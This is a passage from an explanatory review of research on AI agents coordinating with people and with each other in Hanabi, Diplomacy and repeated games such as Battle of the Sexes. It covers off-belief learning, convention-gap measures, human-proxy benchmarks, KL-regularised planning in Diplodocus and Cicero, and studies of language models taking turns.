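Self-play agents learn a code for the light and earn 10 points when paired with copies of themselves. Half of the training runs use "on" for cat and half use it for dog, so agents from different runs earn 10 in about half the pairings and lose 10 in the rest. A level 1 off-belief agent playing Bob treats the light as random. Guessing would then be worth 0 on average, so Bob would quit for 0.5. Alice instead removes the barrier, which lets Bob guess correctly and earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, more than the 1 point she would get by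 quitting. Any two level 1 agents earn 5 points together, even if they come from different training runs.

The cognitive hierarchy, an older approach, also starts from a random player but assumes that the partner's future moves will be random as well. Its first-level player quits for 1 point, because showing the pet to someone who guesses at random would waste 5 points. The off-belief agent finds the better solution because it separates beliefs about the past from expectations about the future.

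Level 2 uses the level 1 strategy as its π₀, level 3 uses level 2, and so on. A level 2 agent can assume that its partner prefers to share useful facts, so it can now infer something about why the partner gave a hint. In theory each level has exactly one solution, so separate training runs should arrive at the same strategy, but small errors accumulate at the higher levels in practice.

The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column uses a behavioural clone of human players as the partner.

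| Agent | Own copy | Another training run | Clone of human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

A level 1 pair can earn almost 21 points with hardly any conventions. Level 1 also scored higher with the clone than Other-Play did, despite scoring lower with copies of itself. Most of the further gain came at level 2.

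The uniqueness result applies only when players take turns. In the corridor game from the opening section, both walkers move at once, and off-belief learning can settle on either side just as self-play can. A designer can fix this by pretending that one walker moves first, but the result may depend on which walker the designer picks. Hu and colleagues also point out that people, unlike their agents, adapt to each other and invent conventions during a game.

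### The convention gap

A low cross-play score shows that two agents misunderstood each other somewhere, but it does not locate the misunderstanding. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, propose a more direct measure. Each time someone plays a card, they calculate the probability that the play will fail given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The convention gap is

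mean literal failure probability − actual failure rate.

If players fail less often than the literal information predicts, the gap is positive.

In their worked example, hints have established that a card is red or blue and that its rank is 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile has reached 3, so the card is playable only if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. The player can rule out some copies. One blue 2 and one blue 3 are already on the pile, and the partner's hand and the discards contain one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and the other blue 3. These are the copies still unaccounted for:

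| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Blue** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The player has no hints about the other cards in the hand, so all eight copies are equally likely. Three of them are playable (one red 2 and two blue 4s), so a player relying only on the hint's literal content would fail with probability 5/8, or 62.5 percent. If people who play such cards fail much less often, something other than the literal content is helping them.

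Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to 425 games between people on the website hanab.live, 2,040 recorded games between people and AI partners, and 4,900 simulated games between rule-based agents. They also ran the off-belief agents, including a fifth level that the original researchers had released without reporting its results. The gaps below are in percentage points, calculated from unrounded figures.

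| Plays by | Literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based agents with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief agents, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief agents, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Off-belief agents, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

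The figure for rule-based agents mostly reflects caution. In 82 percent of their plays the card was certain to succeed, so no gap was possible. The figure is weak evidence about AI agents in general, because off-belief agents behave differently. As their level rises, they play cards that look riskier on a literal reading, but from level 2 on they fail less often than at level 1.

The games between people and AI partners show the effects of a misread hint most clearly. For each game, the software randomly assigned the person one of three agents. Outer gives information that its partner lacks, without accounting for how the partner will react. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular action. Full does the same and also interprets the person's hints as requests to play or discard.

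The cards people played had a similar literal risk of failing with all three agents, between 38 and 41 percent. But 34.4 percent of their plays failed with Outer, compared with 17.6 percent with Intentional and 14.4 percent with Full. When a person played a card straight after a hint, the play failed 30.8 percent of the time with Outer and about 8 percent with each of the others. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the person's whole hand, but people seem to have taken them as advice to play when the agent was only supplying facts. Counting games that ran out of lives as zero, the average score was 2.9 with Outer and 12.1 with Intentional.

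Fukushima and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared each participant's games with different partners, so it does not depend on better players being matched with better agents. Two of the 228 participants made 53 percent of the human plays, and giving every participant equal weight lowers the overall gap with AI partners from 16.4 to 14.6 points.

### What a positive gap does not prove

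Fukushima and colleagues prove that, over enough games, the gap goes to zero if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content, and the player uses only what the game has revealed. So if the gap lasts even though the shuffle was fair and the player used only what the game had revealed, the partner's choices must have conveyed more than their literal content.

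This does not prove a shared convention, because a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards will also produce a positive gap when paired with a player who always plays the hinted card. In simulations, such a pair had a gap of +15.5 points. The records from hanab.live also cannot rule out outside help, such as messages in the chat or the time a partner took to move.

A larger gap also doesn't mean better play. Full's own plays had a gap of +16.9 points and failed 15.4 percent of the time, while Intentional and Outer had gaps of zero and almost never failed, because they stuck to safe cards. A gap near zero can also result when plays that do better than the literal prediction offset others that do worse. The human and simulated games came from different sources, so the difference between +26.2 and −0.6 has more than one possible cause.

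### Hints that point to a different card

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, used the measure to find which conventions people and off-belief agents share. They sorted plays by situation, such as whether the partner had just named the card's colour, and compared the gaps in each.

People and agents were much alike in the common situations. The level 5 agents relied above all on the rule that a colour hint means "play this card". Plays straight after such a hint made up 40 percent of their total. If the hints were read literally, 41.1 percent of those plays should have failed, but only 0.8 percent did, a gap of 40.3 points. The gap for people was almost the same, at 40.9 points.

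The main difference was in hints that refer to a card other than the one pointed to. In one such convention, which experienced players call a finesse, a player hints about one card to get the partner to play another from an agreed position in the hand. Immediately after a colour hint about one card, people often played a different card that no hint had ever touched. Judging by the hints' literal meaning, 69.6 percent of those 193 plays should have failed, but only 5.7 percent did. Across all plays that followed a colour hint about another card, the gap between expected and actual failure rates was 61.3 percentage points for people and 13.7 for level 5, which rarely made such plays.

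Even so, level 5 averaged 24.16 points when paired with a copy of itself. The human games averaged 18.52, with a game scored as zero if the players ran out of lives. An agent can therefore outscore the average human pair while lacking a convention that those pairs use well, so its high score is not evidence that it would understand a finesse from a human partner.

Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the training method may be the reason. Each level interprets hints as if the level below had given them, and a literal-minded player never hints at one card to get another played. If no lower level uses a finesse, the next level has no example to learn from. On the conventions that people and agents share, people were no closer to level 5 than to level 2, so deeper reasoning alone did not explain the difference.

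The human games come from the hanab.live community, which publishes its conventions, including the finesse, and teaches them to newcomers. Pairs who had barely played together still had a gap of 22.1 points, which suggests that they already knew the system. A second collection of games from the same community gave similar results. The findings therefore describe trained members of one population, in roughly the sense of Lewis's definition of a convention, and games played by a family at home might give quite different results.

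Agents can also score worse together just because their levels differ. Two level 1 agents averaged 21.09 points, but a level 1 agent with a level 5 partner averaged 19.33. The level 5 agent's plays failed 13.3 percent of the time after a colour hint from a level 1 partner, compared with about 1 percent after one from a copy of itself. It was treating a statement of fact as an instruction, as people seem to have done with Outer.

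A convention is also hard to remove once an agent has learned several that overlap. When the researchers stopped level 5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, many of the plays came a turn later, and the score fell by 2.03 points. Forbidding the agents to play any card known only by colour hints lowered the score by 5.77 points. Designers who want to replace an agent's convention with a human one may have to change several at once.

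### A benchmark with human proxies

Testing every new agent with people is slow and expensive, so the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2) provides human proxies instead. In the 2025 paper of the same name, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues describe how they built the proxies from 147,621 hanab.live games in two stages, starting with behavioural clones. The clones imitated common moves well but broke down in unfamiliar positions, and the two-player versions scored zero in 11 and 18 percent of games when paired with copies of themselves.

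The researchers then improved the clones through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the human moves. The finished two-player proxies scored zero in at most 0.1 percent of games when paired with copies of themselves. In games they had not trained on, their most likely move still matched the human player's 63 percent of the time, compared with 66 and 71 percent for the clones.

Other developers get 3,079 of the games to train with, and the proxies stay on a server so that nobody can tune an agent to them. A developer registers the experiment in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games. There is also an optional test of how well an agent predicts human moves. These are the first two-player results:

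| Agent | Human games used in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | None | 21.04 |
| Trained with a behavioural clone | Open games | 19.41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions described | None | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 |
| Behavioural clone alone | Open games | 2.12 |

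The proxies averaged 22.76 with each other, so the off-belief agent came within two points of them without any human data. Other-Play had a median of 19 but an average of 13.91, as one would expect if most games went well and a sizeable minority scored zero. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains with varied partners and had worked well in the kitchen game, did no better.

Clone-based training did poorly mainly because it had too few examples. When Dizdarević and colleagues used a clone trained on the full collection, the same approach scored 22.59, nearly the same as the proxies. Small samples of human play had been enough to choose between driving on the left and on the right, but Hanabi players have many conventions, and some rarely come up.

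The language model DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games in each version of the test. A written account of the community's conventions nearly doubled its score in the two-player game, but raised it only from 14.38 to 14.62 in the three-player game. Both three-player scores were higher than those of the agents the researchers trained on the open human games or on no human games, though the researchers had no off-belief agent for three players. Because DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, its results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

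Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the proxies against real people, and the finesse is a reason to do so. Fukushima and Puphal trained a simple clone on 1,700 of the open games. It learned the rule about colour hints but not the indirect ones, where its gap was −5.7 points compared with +61.3 for people. A clone of level 5 trained on the same amount of data kept most of level 5's conventions, so the method was not at fault. The clone of human players seems to have lost the habits that appeared too rarely in its data. The benchmark's proxies learned from far more games and may have kept them, but nobody has checked. If they did not, an agent could do well on the benchmark and still misread a finesse.

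### The partners people prefer

Even if an agent scores well with real people, they may not want it as a partner. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play with a rule-based agent and a learned agent trained to play with unfamiliar teammates, without telling them which was which. The study found no statistical difference in the scores, but participants generally viewed the learned agent negatively. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, they found it unpredictable and untrustworthy even when the team scored well.

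The result left open whether people would dislike every agent that had learned the game for itself. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) answered this in a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, in which 241 people each played four games with one agent and four with another. Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, above the rule-based agents. People again rated Other-Play poorly, about the same as the better rule-based agent, although it had the highest average score of any agent when paired with unrelated programs.

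People's scores with an agent only weakly predicted how they rated it. With an agent that moved at random excluded, the correlation was 0.20, so scores accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in ratings. An agent's average score with unrelated programs did not correlate significantly with the ratings.

Obvious mistakes seem to have mattered more. Participants could press a button to flag any move by their partner that looked questionable. In 43 percent of the flagged plays, the agent should already have known that the card was unplayable. In 13 percent of the flagged discards, it should have known that the card was playable. A person can object to such moves without knowing any convention. Siu and colleagues suggest training agents to avoid moves that look irrational to a partner, even if those moves might help later, or explaining such moves to the person beforehand.

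## Diplomacy: self-taught agents among human players

Teammates in Overcooked and Hanabi share one score, but Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe in the early 1900s, is a mixed-motive game. Seven players compete for territory and only one can win outright, yet a player who never cooperates with a rival rarely gets far. In the no-press version, players cannot talk, so they can propose an alliance only through their moves.

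### Orders that have to match

The map has 75 provinces, of which 34 are supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and the same number of units, and can build more units by capturing more centres. A player with 18 centres wins. If the survivors agree to a draw, researchers usually divide the points in proportion to the square of each player's centre count. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get 66, 23 and 11 percent. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 percent each.

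Every turn, players secretly write an order for each of their units, then reveal the orders together. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, support another unit, or carry an army across water. All units are equally strong and only one can occupy a province, so an attack on a defended province needs support.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which Germany needs Italy's help to keep France out of Burgundy. France orders its unit in Paris into Burgundy, and Germany orders its unit in Munich there too. The two units bounce, so neither gets in. If a French unit in Marseilles supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont, it cuts that support, and the units from Paris and Munich bounce again.

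Players can also support each other's units, but a support order names one move and has no effect if the other player orders a different move. Suppose an Italian unit holds Burgundy, and France, with a unit in Paris, and Germany, with a unit in Munich, both want to force it out. Suppose also that the player who takes the province gains 2 and the one who helps gains 1.

| | Germany moves in | Germany supports France |
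|---|---|---|
| **France moves in** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **France supports Germany** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both move, the three units have equal strength and neither attack succeeds. If both give support, there is no move to support. The two successful attacks are both equilibria, and each player prefers a different one, as in the dropped phone call. A real turn is much harder because a unit has 26 legal orders on average, and a player often has more than 10²⁰ ways to combine them.

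### DORA with two players and with seven

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, without any human games. At each position in a training game, it went through three steps:

1. A neural network proposed up to 50 combinations of orders for each player.
2. The program treated the turn as a small game among those proposals, with a second network estimating what each resulting position was worth, and computed an approximate Nash equilibrium.
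3. It played that equilibrium and trained both networks on the result.

The network might never propose some good combinations of orders, so DORA also tried changing the orders of a few neighbouring units at a time and kept the changes that did better.

The researchers first tested this on a two-player version, France against Austria. Five leading players from the website webDiplomacy, ranked between 1st and 29th at this version, played 26 games against DORA. DORA scored 87 percent, or 78 percent after a correction for luck. With two players the game is zero-sum, so DORA did not need to share any human conventions. But DORA had not solved the game, since another program trained only to beat it won 90.5 percent of their games.

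For the seven-player game, the researchers needed opponents that played in a human style, so they used SearchBot. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this agent, which was trained to imitate 46,148 online games and then looked one turn ahead for improvements. SearchBot scored an average of 26.6 percent in 116 anonymous games with people on webDiplomacy, which put it in the top 2 percent of players.

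Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of an agent in a game with six copies of another. They also trained a second DORA from a different random starting point and an agent that began with networks trained on human games and then improved by self-play. The table gives the single agent's average score, with one standard error.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
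| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% ± 1.5 |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% ± 0.4 |
| First DORA | Second DORA | 7.5% ± 1.0 |
| Second DORA | First DORA | 3.2% ± 0.7 |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% ± 2.4 |
| SearchBot | Human-start agent | 0.5% ± 0.2 |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% ± 0.7 |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% ± 0.4 |

### Incompatible equilibria or weak play?

The researchers concluded that Diplomacy has several incompatible equilibria and that DORA had learned one very different from the one people play. A simpler explanation is that DORA played well with two players and badly with seven.

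A difference in skill alone cannot explain these scores. A lone SearchBot scored 1.1 percent among six DORAs, when it should have done far better than an even share of 14.3 percent if DORA were just a worse player. DORA wasn't just a better player either, since a lone DORA scored only 11.0 percent among six SearchBots. The results for the two DORAs trained with the same method also can't be explained by skill alone. If one had turned out stronger, it should have scored above an even share among copies of the other, but both scored far below that.

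Matching support orders do not by themselves let six copies of an agent beat any outsider. When the researchers retrained SearchBot with the kind of network that DORA used, one retrained copy among six originals scored 13.9 percent, almost exactly an even share. Two agents built separately from human games could therefore play together without loss, unlike two built separately by self-play. The type of network did not explain SearchBot's poor results among six DORAs, because the retrained version scored 0.5 percent there, no better than the original.

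The human-start agent got worse against human-like opponents as it practiced more with copies of itself. It scored 36.3 percent against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but only 28.4 percent after 300,000. The network that proposed its moves during self-play stayed fixed as a model of human play. When the researchers let this network learn too, the agent scored 20.5 percent after 100,000 updates instead of 34.3. Self-play seems to have moved the agents away from human habits, and keeping the proposal network fixed slowed that change.

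DORA did have weaknesses, though. The researchers gave the seven-player version a smaller network than the two-player one to save computing time. An agent trained from scratch without the search for extra moves scored 3.5 percent among six SearchBots, and 8.0 percent after a short period of further training with that search. Some of DORA's shortfall may therefore come from good moves it never found.

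Expert players later found both kinds of fault in DORA. In a follow-up paper, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked three experts to review games it had played with people, without telling them which agent was which. One wrote that DORA "makes easily avoidable blunders even when working alone", a fault unrelated to conventions. Another thought that its support orders were pretty good but that it misjudged what people were likely to do and took no account of vindictiveness. As Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect that Russia would not attack.

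The case for incompatible habits is strong, but these tests cannot show how much of DORA's poor score each fault explains. It is also unclear whether the habits are Nash equilibria. An idealised version of DORA's method is proven to reach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but there is no such guarantee for seven players.

Self-play had already produced a program that beat professionals at six-player poker, so having more than two players is not enough to cause the problem. Anthony and colleagues point out that poker players often fold until only two remain, and that the rules forbid collusion. In Diplomacy, two-player situations are rare and alliances are essential.

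### Adding a penalty for unusual moves

An agent can avoid DORA's problem by copying people, but a copy inherits their limits and usually plays worse than the people it learned from. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a compromise called piKL. The agent looks ahead for good moves but pays a penalty for departing from human play. It chooses the strategy π that maximises

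expected reward − λ · D(π, τ).

Here τ is a behavioural clone's estimate of how likely a person is to make each move. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(π, τ) = Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*) / τ(*a*)), summed over the possible moves *a*.

The penalty for departing from human play is zero when the agent plays exactly as people do, and it grows as the agent puts more weight on moves that people rarely make. The number λ sets how heavily this penalty counts against reward. The agent imitates people when λ is very large and pursues only reward when λ is zero.

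If *Q*(*a*) is the average reward that the agent expects from move *a*, piKL plays each move with a probability proportional to

exp[(*Q*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*)) / (κ + λ)].

The planning temperature κ adds some randomness early in the calculation and shrinks as the calculation continues. Once κ reaches zero, the expression simplifies to τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ), the human probability multiplied by a factor that increases with reward.

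Suppose people choose between a move worth 0.5, which they play 90 percent of the time, and a move worth 0.6, which they play 10 percent of the time. The second move's advantage of 0.1 multiplies the 9 to 1 odds in favour of the first by exp(−0.1/λ).

| λ | Odds of the first move | Probability of the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 0.905 = 8.14 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 9 × 0.368 = 3.31 | 77% |
| 0.01 | 9 × 0.000045 = 0.0004 | 0.04% |

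At λ = 1, the agent plays almost the same way a person does. At λ = 0.01, it almost always takes the better move, even though nine in ten people would choose the other one. The two moves are equally likely when λ = 0.1/log 9, or about 0.046.

The rarer a move is among people, the larger its penalty, so an unusual move has to score enough extra to make up for it. Always playing the second move brings a penalty of λ × log(1/0.1), or about 2.3λ. At λ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.023, so the agent scores 0.6 − 0.023 = 0.577. Copying people exactly brings no penalty but scores only 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.51. At λ = 0.1 the penalty rises to 0.23, so always playing the second move scores only 0.37 and copying people is better.

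In Diplomacy, the value of a move also depends on what the other six players do, so the program runs the calculation for all seven players at once. In each round, it draws a move for each player from that player's current probabilities, updates its estimate of what each move is worth, and adjusts the probabilities accordingly.

Jacob and colleagues tested several values of λ. With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted the orders in 226 human games about as well as the clone did, and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone in games against six copies of it. At 0.001, it scored about 5 percent higher than the same search with no penalty, and its predictions were about 6 percent more accurate. A small penalty thus made the agent's play both better and more human, at least against opponents mostly trained on human games. DORA predicted only 29.1 percent of human orders, as one would expect of an agent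 with different habits, though a weak agent would also predict badly.

Unlike observationally augmented self-play, which uses human data only in training, piKL applies its penalty each time the agent plans a move.

### Predicting with one λ and playing with another

In piKL, a single λ determines both what the agent expects of others and how the agent itself behaves, but the best value differs between the two.

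Suppose a neighbour is choosing between the two moves above, and the agent can support only one of them. If the agent models the neighbour with λ = 0.01, it will be almost certain that the neighbour will make the second move, and will support that one. But the neighbour, like most people, will probably make the first, and the support will be wasted. A model with λ = 0.1 gives the first move a probability of 77 percent, so the agent supports it. When the agent faces the same choice with its own unit, though, it has no reason to follow the λ = 0.1 model and make the worse move three times in four.

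Bakhtin and colleagues built this into Diplodocus, their successor to DORA. Its planning method, DiL-piKL, replaces the single λ with a range. During planning, each player's λ is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, so the other players may be anything from strong optimisers to close imitators of typical play. Diplodocus then picks its own move with λ = 0.0001. Planning still draws Diplodocus's λ from the full range because the other players do not know what kind of player they are facing, and will respond to it as they would to anyone.

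On the first turn, the agent uses higher λ values throughout and plays with λ = 0.01. This makes its openings more varied and closer to the ones people choose.

For comparison, the researchers built a simpler agent, BRBot, which treats every other player as an exact copy of the clone and plays the best response. Clones blunder more often than people do, so an agent trained to exploit a clone learns to count on mistakes that people may not make. The range of λ instead models the other players as avoiding very bad moves.

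Diplodocus also used DiL-piKL during self-play, starting from networks trained on about 46,000 human games. This taught it what a position is worth when everyone plays on roughly as people do but with fewer blunders. Adding DiL-piKL only during play, to networks trained by imitation, barely improved their scores. Of the two versions, Diplodocus-High trained with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1. As training went on, DORA's play moved further from people's, while Diplodocus-High improved its score and still predicted human moves well.

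### A tournament with 62 people

The researchers then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four agents, and each agent played 50 games. The people knew that one of the seven players was a program, but everyone was anonymous, so they couldn't gang up on it. The organisers paid people by the hour instead of by result, to discourage cheating. The ranking below covers the 43 participants, human or not, who played at least five games. It corrects for the strength of the opposition and the country each player drew.

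| Agent | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins, again one standard error, are wide. The person in second place averaged 25 percent over 13 games, with a margin of 6 points. Bakhtin and colleagues say that the results do not conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or even better than BRBot. They claim only that it plays at least at the level of the experts in this group. Two people had higher averages than either version, but one had played two games and the other one. The contractor that ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

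Diplodocus-High led DORA by 14 points, nearly three times the standard error of the difference, but its lead over BRBot was smaller than the standard error. In a separate test among programs, the two Diplodocus agents scored 29 and 28 percent and BRBot scored 18, each with a margin of 1 point. That gap is much larger than chance would explain, but five of the eight opponents also planned with DiL-piKL, which may have favoured Diplodocus.

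DORA's 13 percent is close to an even share, so it was a roughly average player among a mixed group of people. The harm from its unfamiliar habits is easier to see in comparison with its two-player record, where it beat some of the best players in the world, or with Diplodocus, which had the human starting point and the penalty but otherwise learned in much the same way.

All three experts chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest of the four and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which one. Two put Diplodocus-Low first, while the third rated it very weak. Their comments also show that human-like habits do not make an agent a good ally. Diplodocus-High often kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined it. Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, and sometimes won a partner over and then abandoned the alliance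 before either side had gained anything from it.

The penalty did not remove every surprise. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra, who helped to develop a later Diplomacy agent, recalls a game in which Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home centre early on. Players of the no-press game often take that as an act of war, but Diplodocus still finished in an extremely strong position. Breaking human expectations can therefore help an agent in a competitive game, which is why the agent's own λ is low.

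### Cicero: agreeing on the orders beforehand

In the full game, players hold private conversations before they write their orders. They can tell each other who will move and who will support, but these promises aren't binding. An agent trained only through self-play would not learn the English it needs for these conversations.

Meta's agent Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, introduced in 2022, combined a planner with a language model. The language model had trained on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 games between people. The two parts worked together as follows:

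1. The planner predicted what every player would do, given the board and the conversations so far. It used networks trained by self-play with a penalty for straying from human behaviour.
2. It chose a move for Cicero, and a move for the player it was talking to. The partner's move had to be one that the partner might plausibly make, and among those it was the one that helped Cicero most.
3. The language model wrote a message that fitted this pair of moves, such as a request for support into Bulgaria in return for a favour.
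4. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave too much away.

Cicero replanned every time it sent or received a message. Its messages described the move it was planning at that moment, which made it more honest and easier to coordinate with. But it played its latest plan, so its orders could still differ from what it had told a partner earlier.

Giving the language model the board and the intended moves, as well as the conversation, made its messages more consistent with the plan for the next moves. Experts judged messages written for 126 situations, before any filtering. The share consistent with the plan rose from 76 percent with the conversation alone to 93 percent with all three.

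Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, and the other players did not know it was a program. It sent 5,277 messages, averaged more than twice the human players' score, and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues cite DORA's poor results among people as a reason for keeping Cicero's play close to human play.

The league result does not show how much the conversation contributed, since the planner was already strong. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) examined this in two dozen further games, in which people spent more than 200 hours in total playing with Cicero. Cicero consistently outplayed them but was poor at persuasion and deception, and the researchers concluded that it won through strategy. An agent can apparently fit in with people well enough to beat them and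 still be a limited negotiator.

More recent work has made it easier to use language models in Diplomacy. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model to choose orders one unit at a time. It outperformed Cicero with 1.5 percent as much training data. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) wrote software that describes the board in text so that language models can play the full game without special training. Larger models did best, but smaller ones played adequately. Both projects are mainly about playing strength, while *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) examines negotiation. It uses a language model to label the tactics in people's and models' messages, so that researchers can compare them and see which tactics are associated with success.

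## Language models that must take turns or find the obvious choice

Cicero needed a separate planner, with networks trained for Diplomacy, to choose its moves. A general-purpose language model can instead play a game from a written description, using what it learned about people from the large record of human behaviour in its training text. It might therefore already know human conventions. Researchers have tested this with a repeated game that people often solve by taking turns, and with questions where two players must pick the same answer without talking.

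### Taking turns

In the turn-taking game, called Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet.

| | Partner picks football | Partner picks ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

If they play once, each prefers a different equilibrium, as in the dropped phone call. If they play ten times, they can alternate, which gives each 5 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 85 points. Alternation is an equilibrium of the repeated game because a player who breaks the pattern while the other keeps to it gets nothing that round. Football every time is also an equilibrium, but it gives one player 100 points and the other 70. In a third equilibrium, each randomises, picking their own favourite with probability 10/17. They then match in 48 percent of rounds, and each averages 4.1 points a round, compared with 8.5 from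 alternating.

People often settle into taking turns. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would do the same by pairing GPT-4 and four other models with a simple program that alternated, starting with the model's favourite option. Each model chose between options labelled F and J and saw all earlier rounds before each choice.

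GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so it matched its partner in only half the rounds. It scored 50 points instead of 85, and its partner scored 35. Changing the order of the options, the letters, the currency or the cover story made no difference. When the researchers gradually changed the payoffs so that GPT-4 came to prefer the other option, it stuck to that one instead.

Stubbornness would have earned GPT-4 100 points against a partner who always gave in, but this partner never did. When the researchers also asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move, its predictions followed the alternating pattern from round 5. When it predicted the same game as an outside observer, it followed the pattern from round 3. GPT-4 predicted its partner correctly but did not play the best response to that prediction. Showing it more examples of how people play, which had steered the simulated vehicles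 towards the local convention, would not obviously have fixed this.

### Predicting first, then choosing

To fix this, Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. With this prompt, GPT-4 alternated from round 5, or from round 6 in the preprint, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023). If it played its favourite option in the first four rounds and then alternated, it would score 71 points against the alternating program.

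The published version added a trial with 195 people. Each played ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. They were told that their partner might be a person or a program, but it was always GPT-4, with the predict-first prompt for one group and without it for the other.

In Battle of the Sexes, people scored more with the prompted version of GPT-4 (regression estimate 0.74, 95% CI 0.32 to 1.15). They also matched its choices more often (0.33, 95% CI 0.15 to 0.51) and were more likely to think they had played with a person. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt slightly increased joint cooperation but had no clear effect on people's scores. No two people played each other, so the trial doesn't show how GPT-4 compares with a human partner.

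These results probably describe older models better than current ones. GPT-4 had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning first, whereas many later models reason before they answer by default. Akata and colleagues suggested a similar change, which was to build a prediction step into models.

### Newer models in the same game

In *FAIRGAME* (February 2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had two copies of each model play the ten-round game with the same payoffs. By the end, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched almost every time, while copies of Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to match. The researchers had told each copy to be cooperative or selfish, and selfish pairs matched far less often, so these averages partly reflect the instructions.

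In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), models that could exchange messages coordinated less well in this game than models that could not. This result is tentative because it comes from a reduced number of runs.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest survey, covering 25 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 38 games. Coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, a much narrower range than the 1.5 to 71.5 percent for cooperation. However, the coordination score combines Battle of the Sexes with five other games, including matching pennies. In matching pennies, one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, so a perfect score is not the goal. The newest models also played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game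 and opponent.

None of these three studies included human players, so they don't show whether a newer model would coordinate with a person. The "humans" playing Battle of the Sexes in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) are all simulated by programs that weigh losses more heavily than gains, as people tend to.

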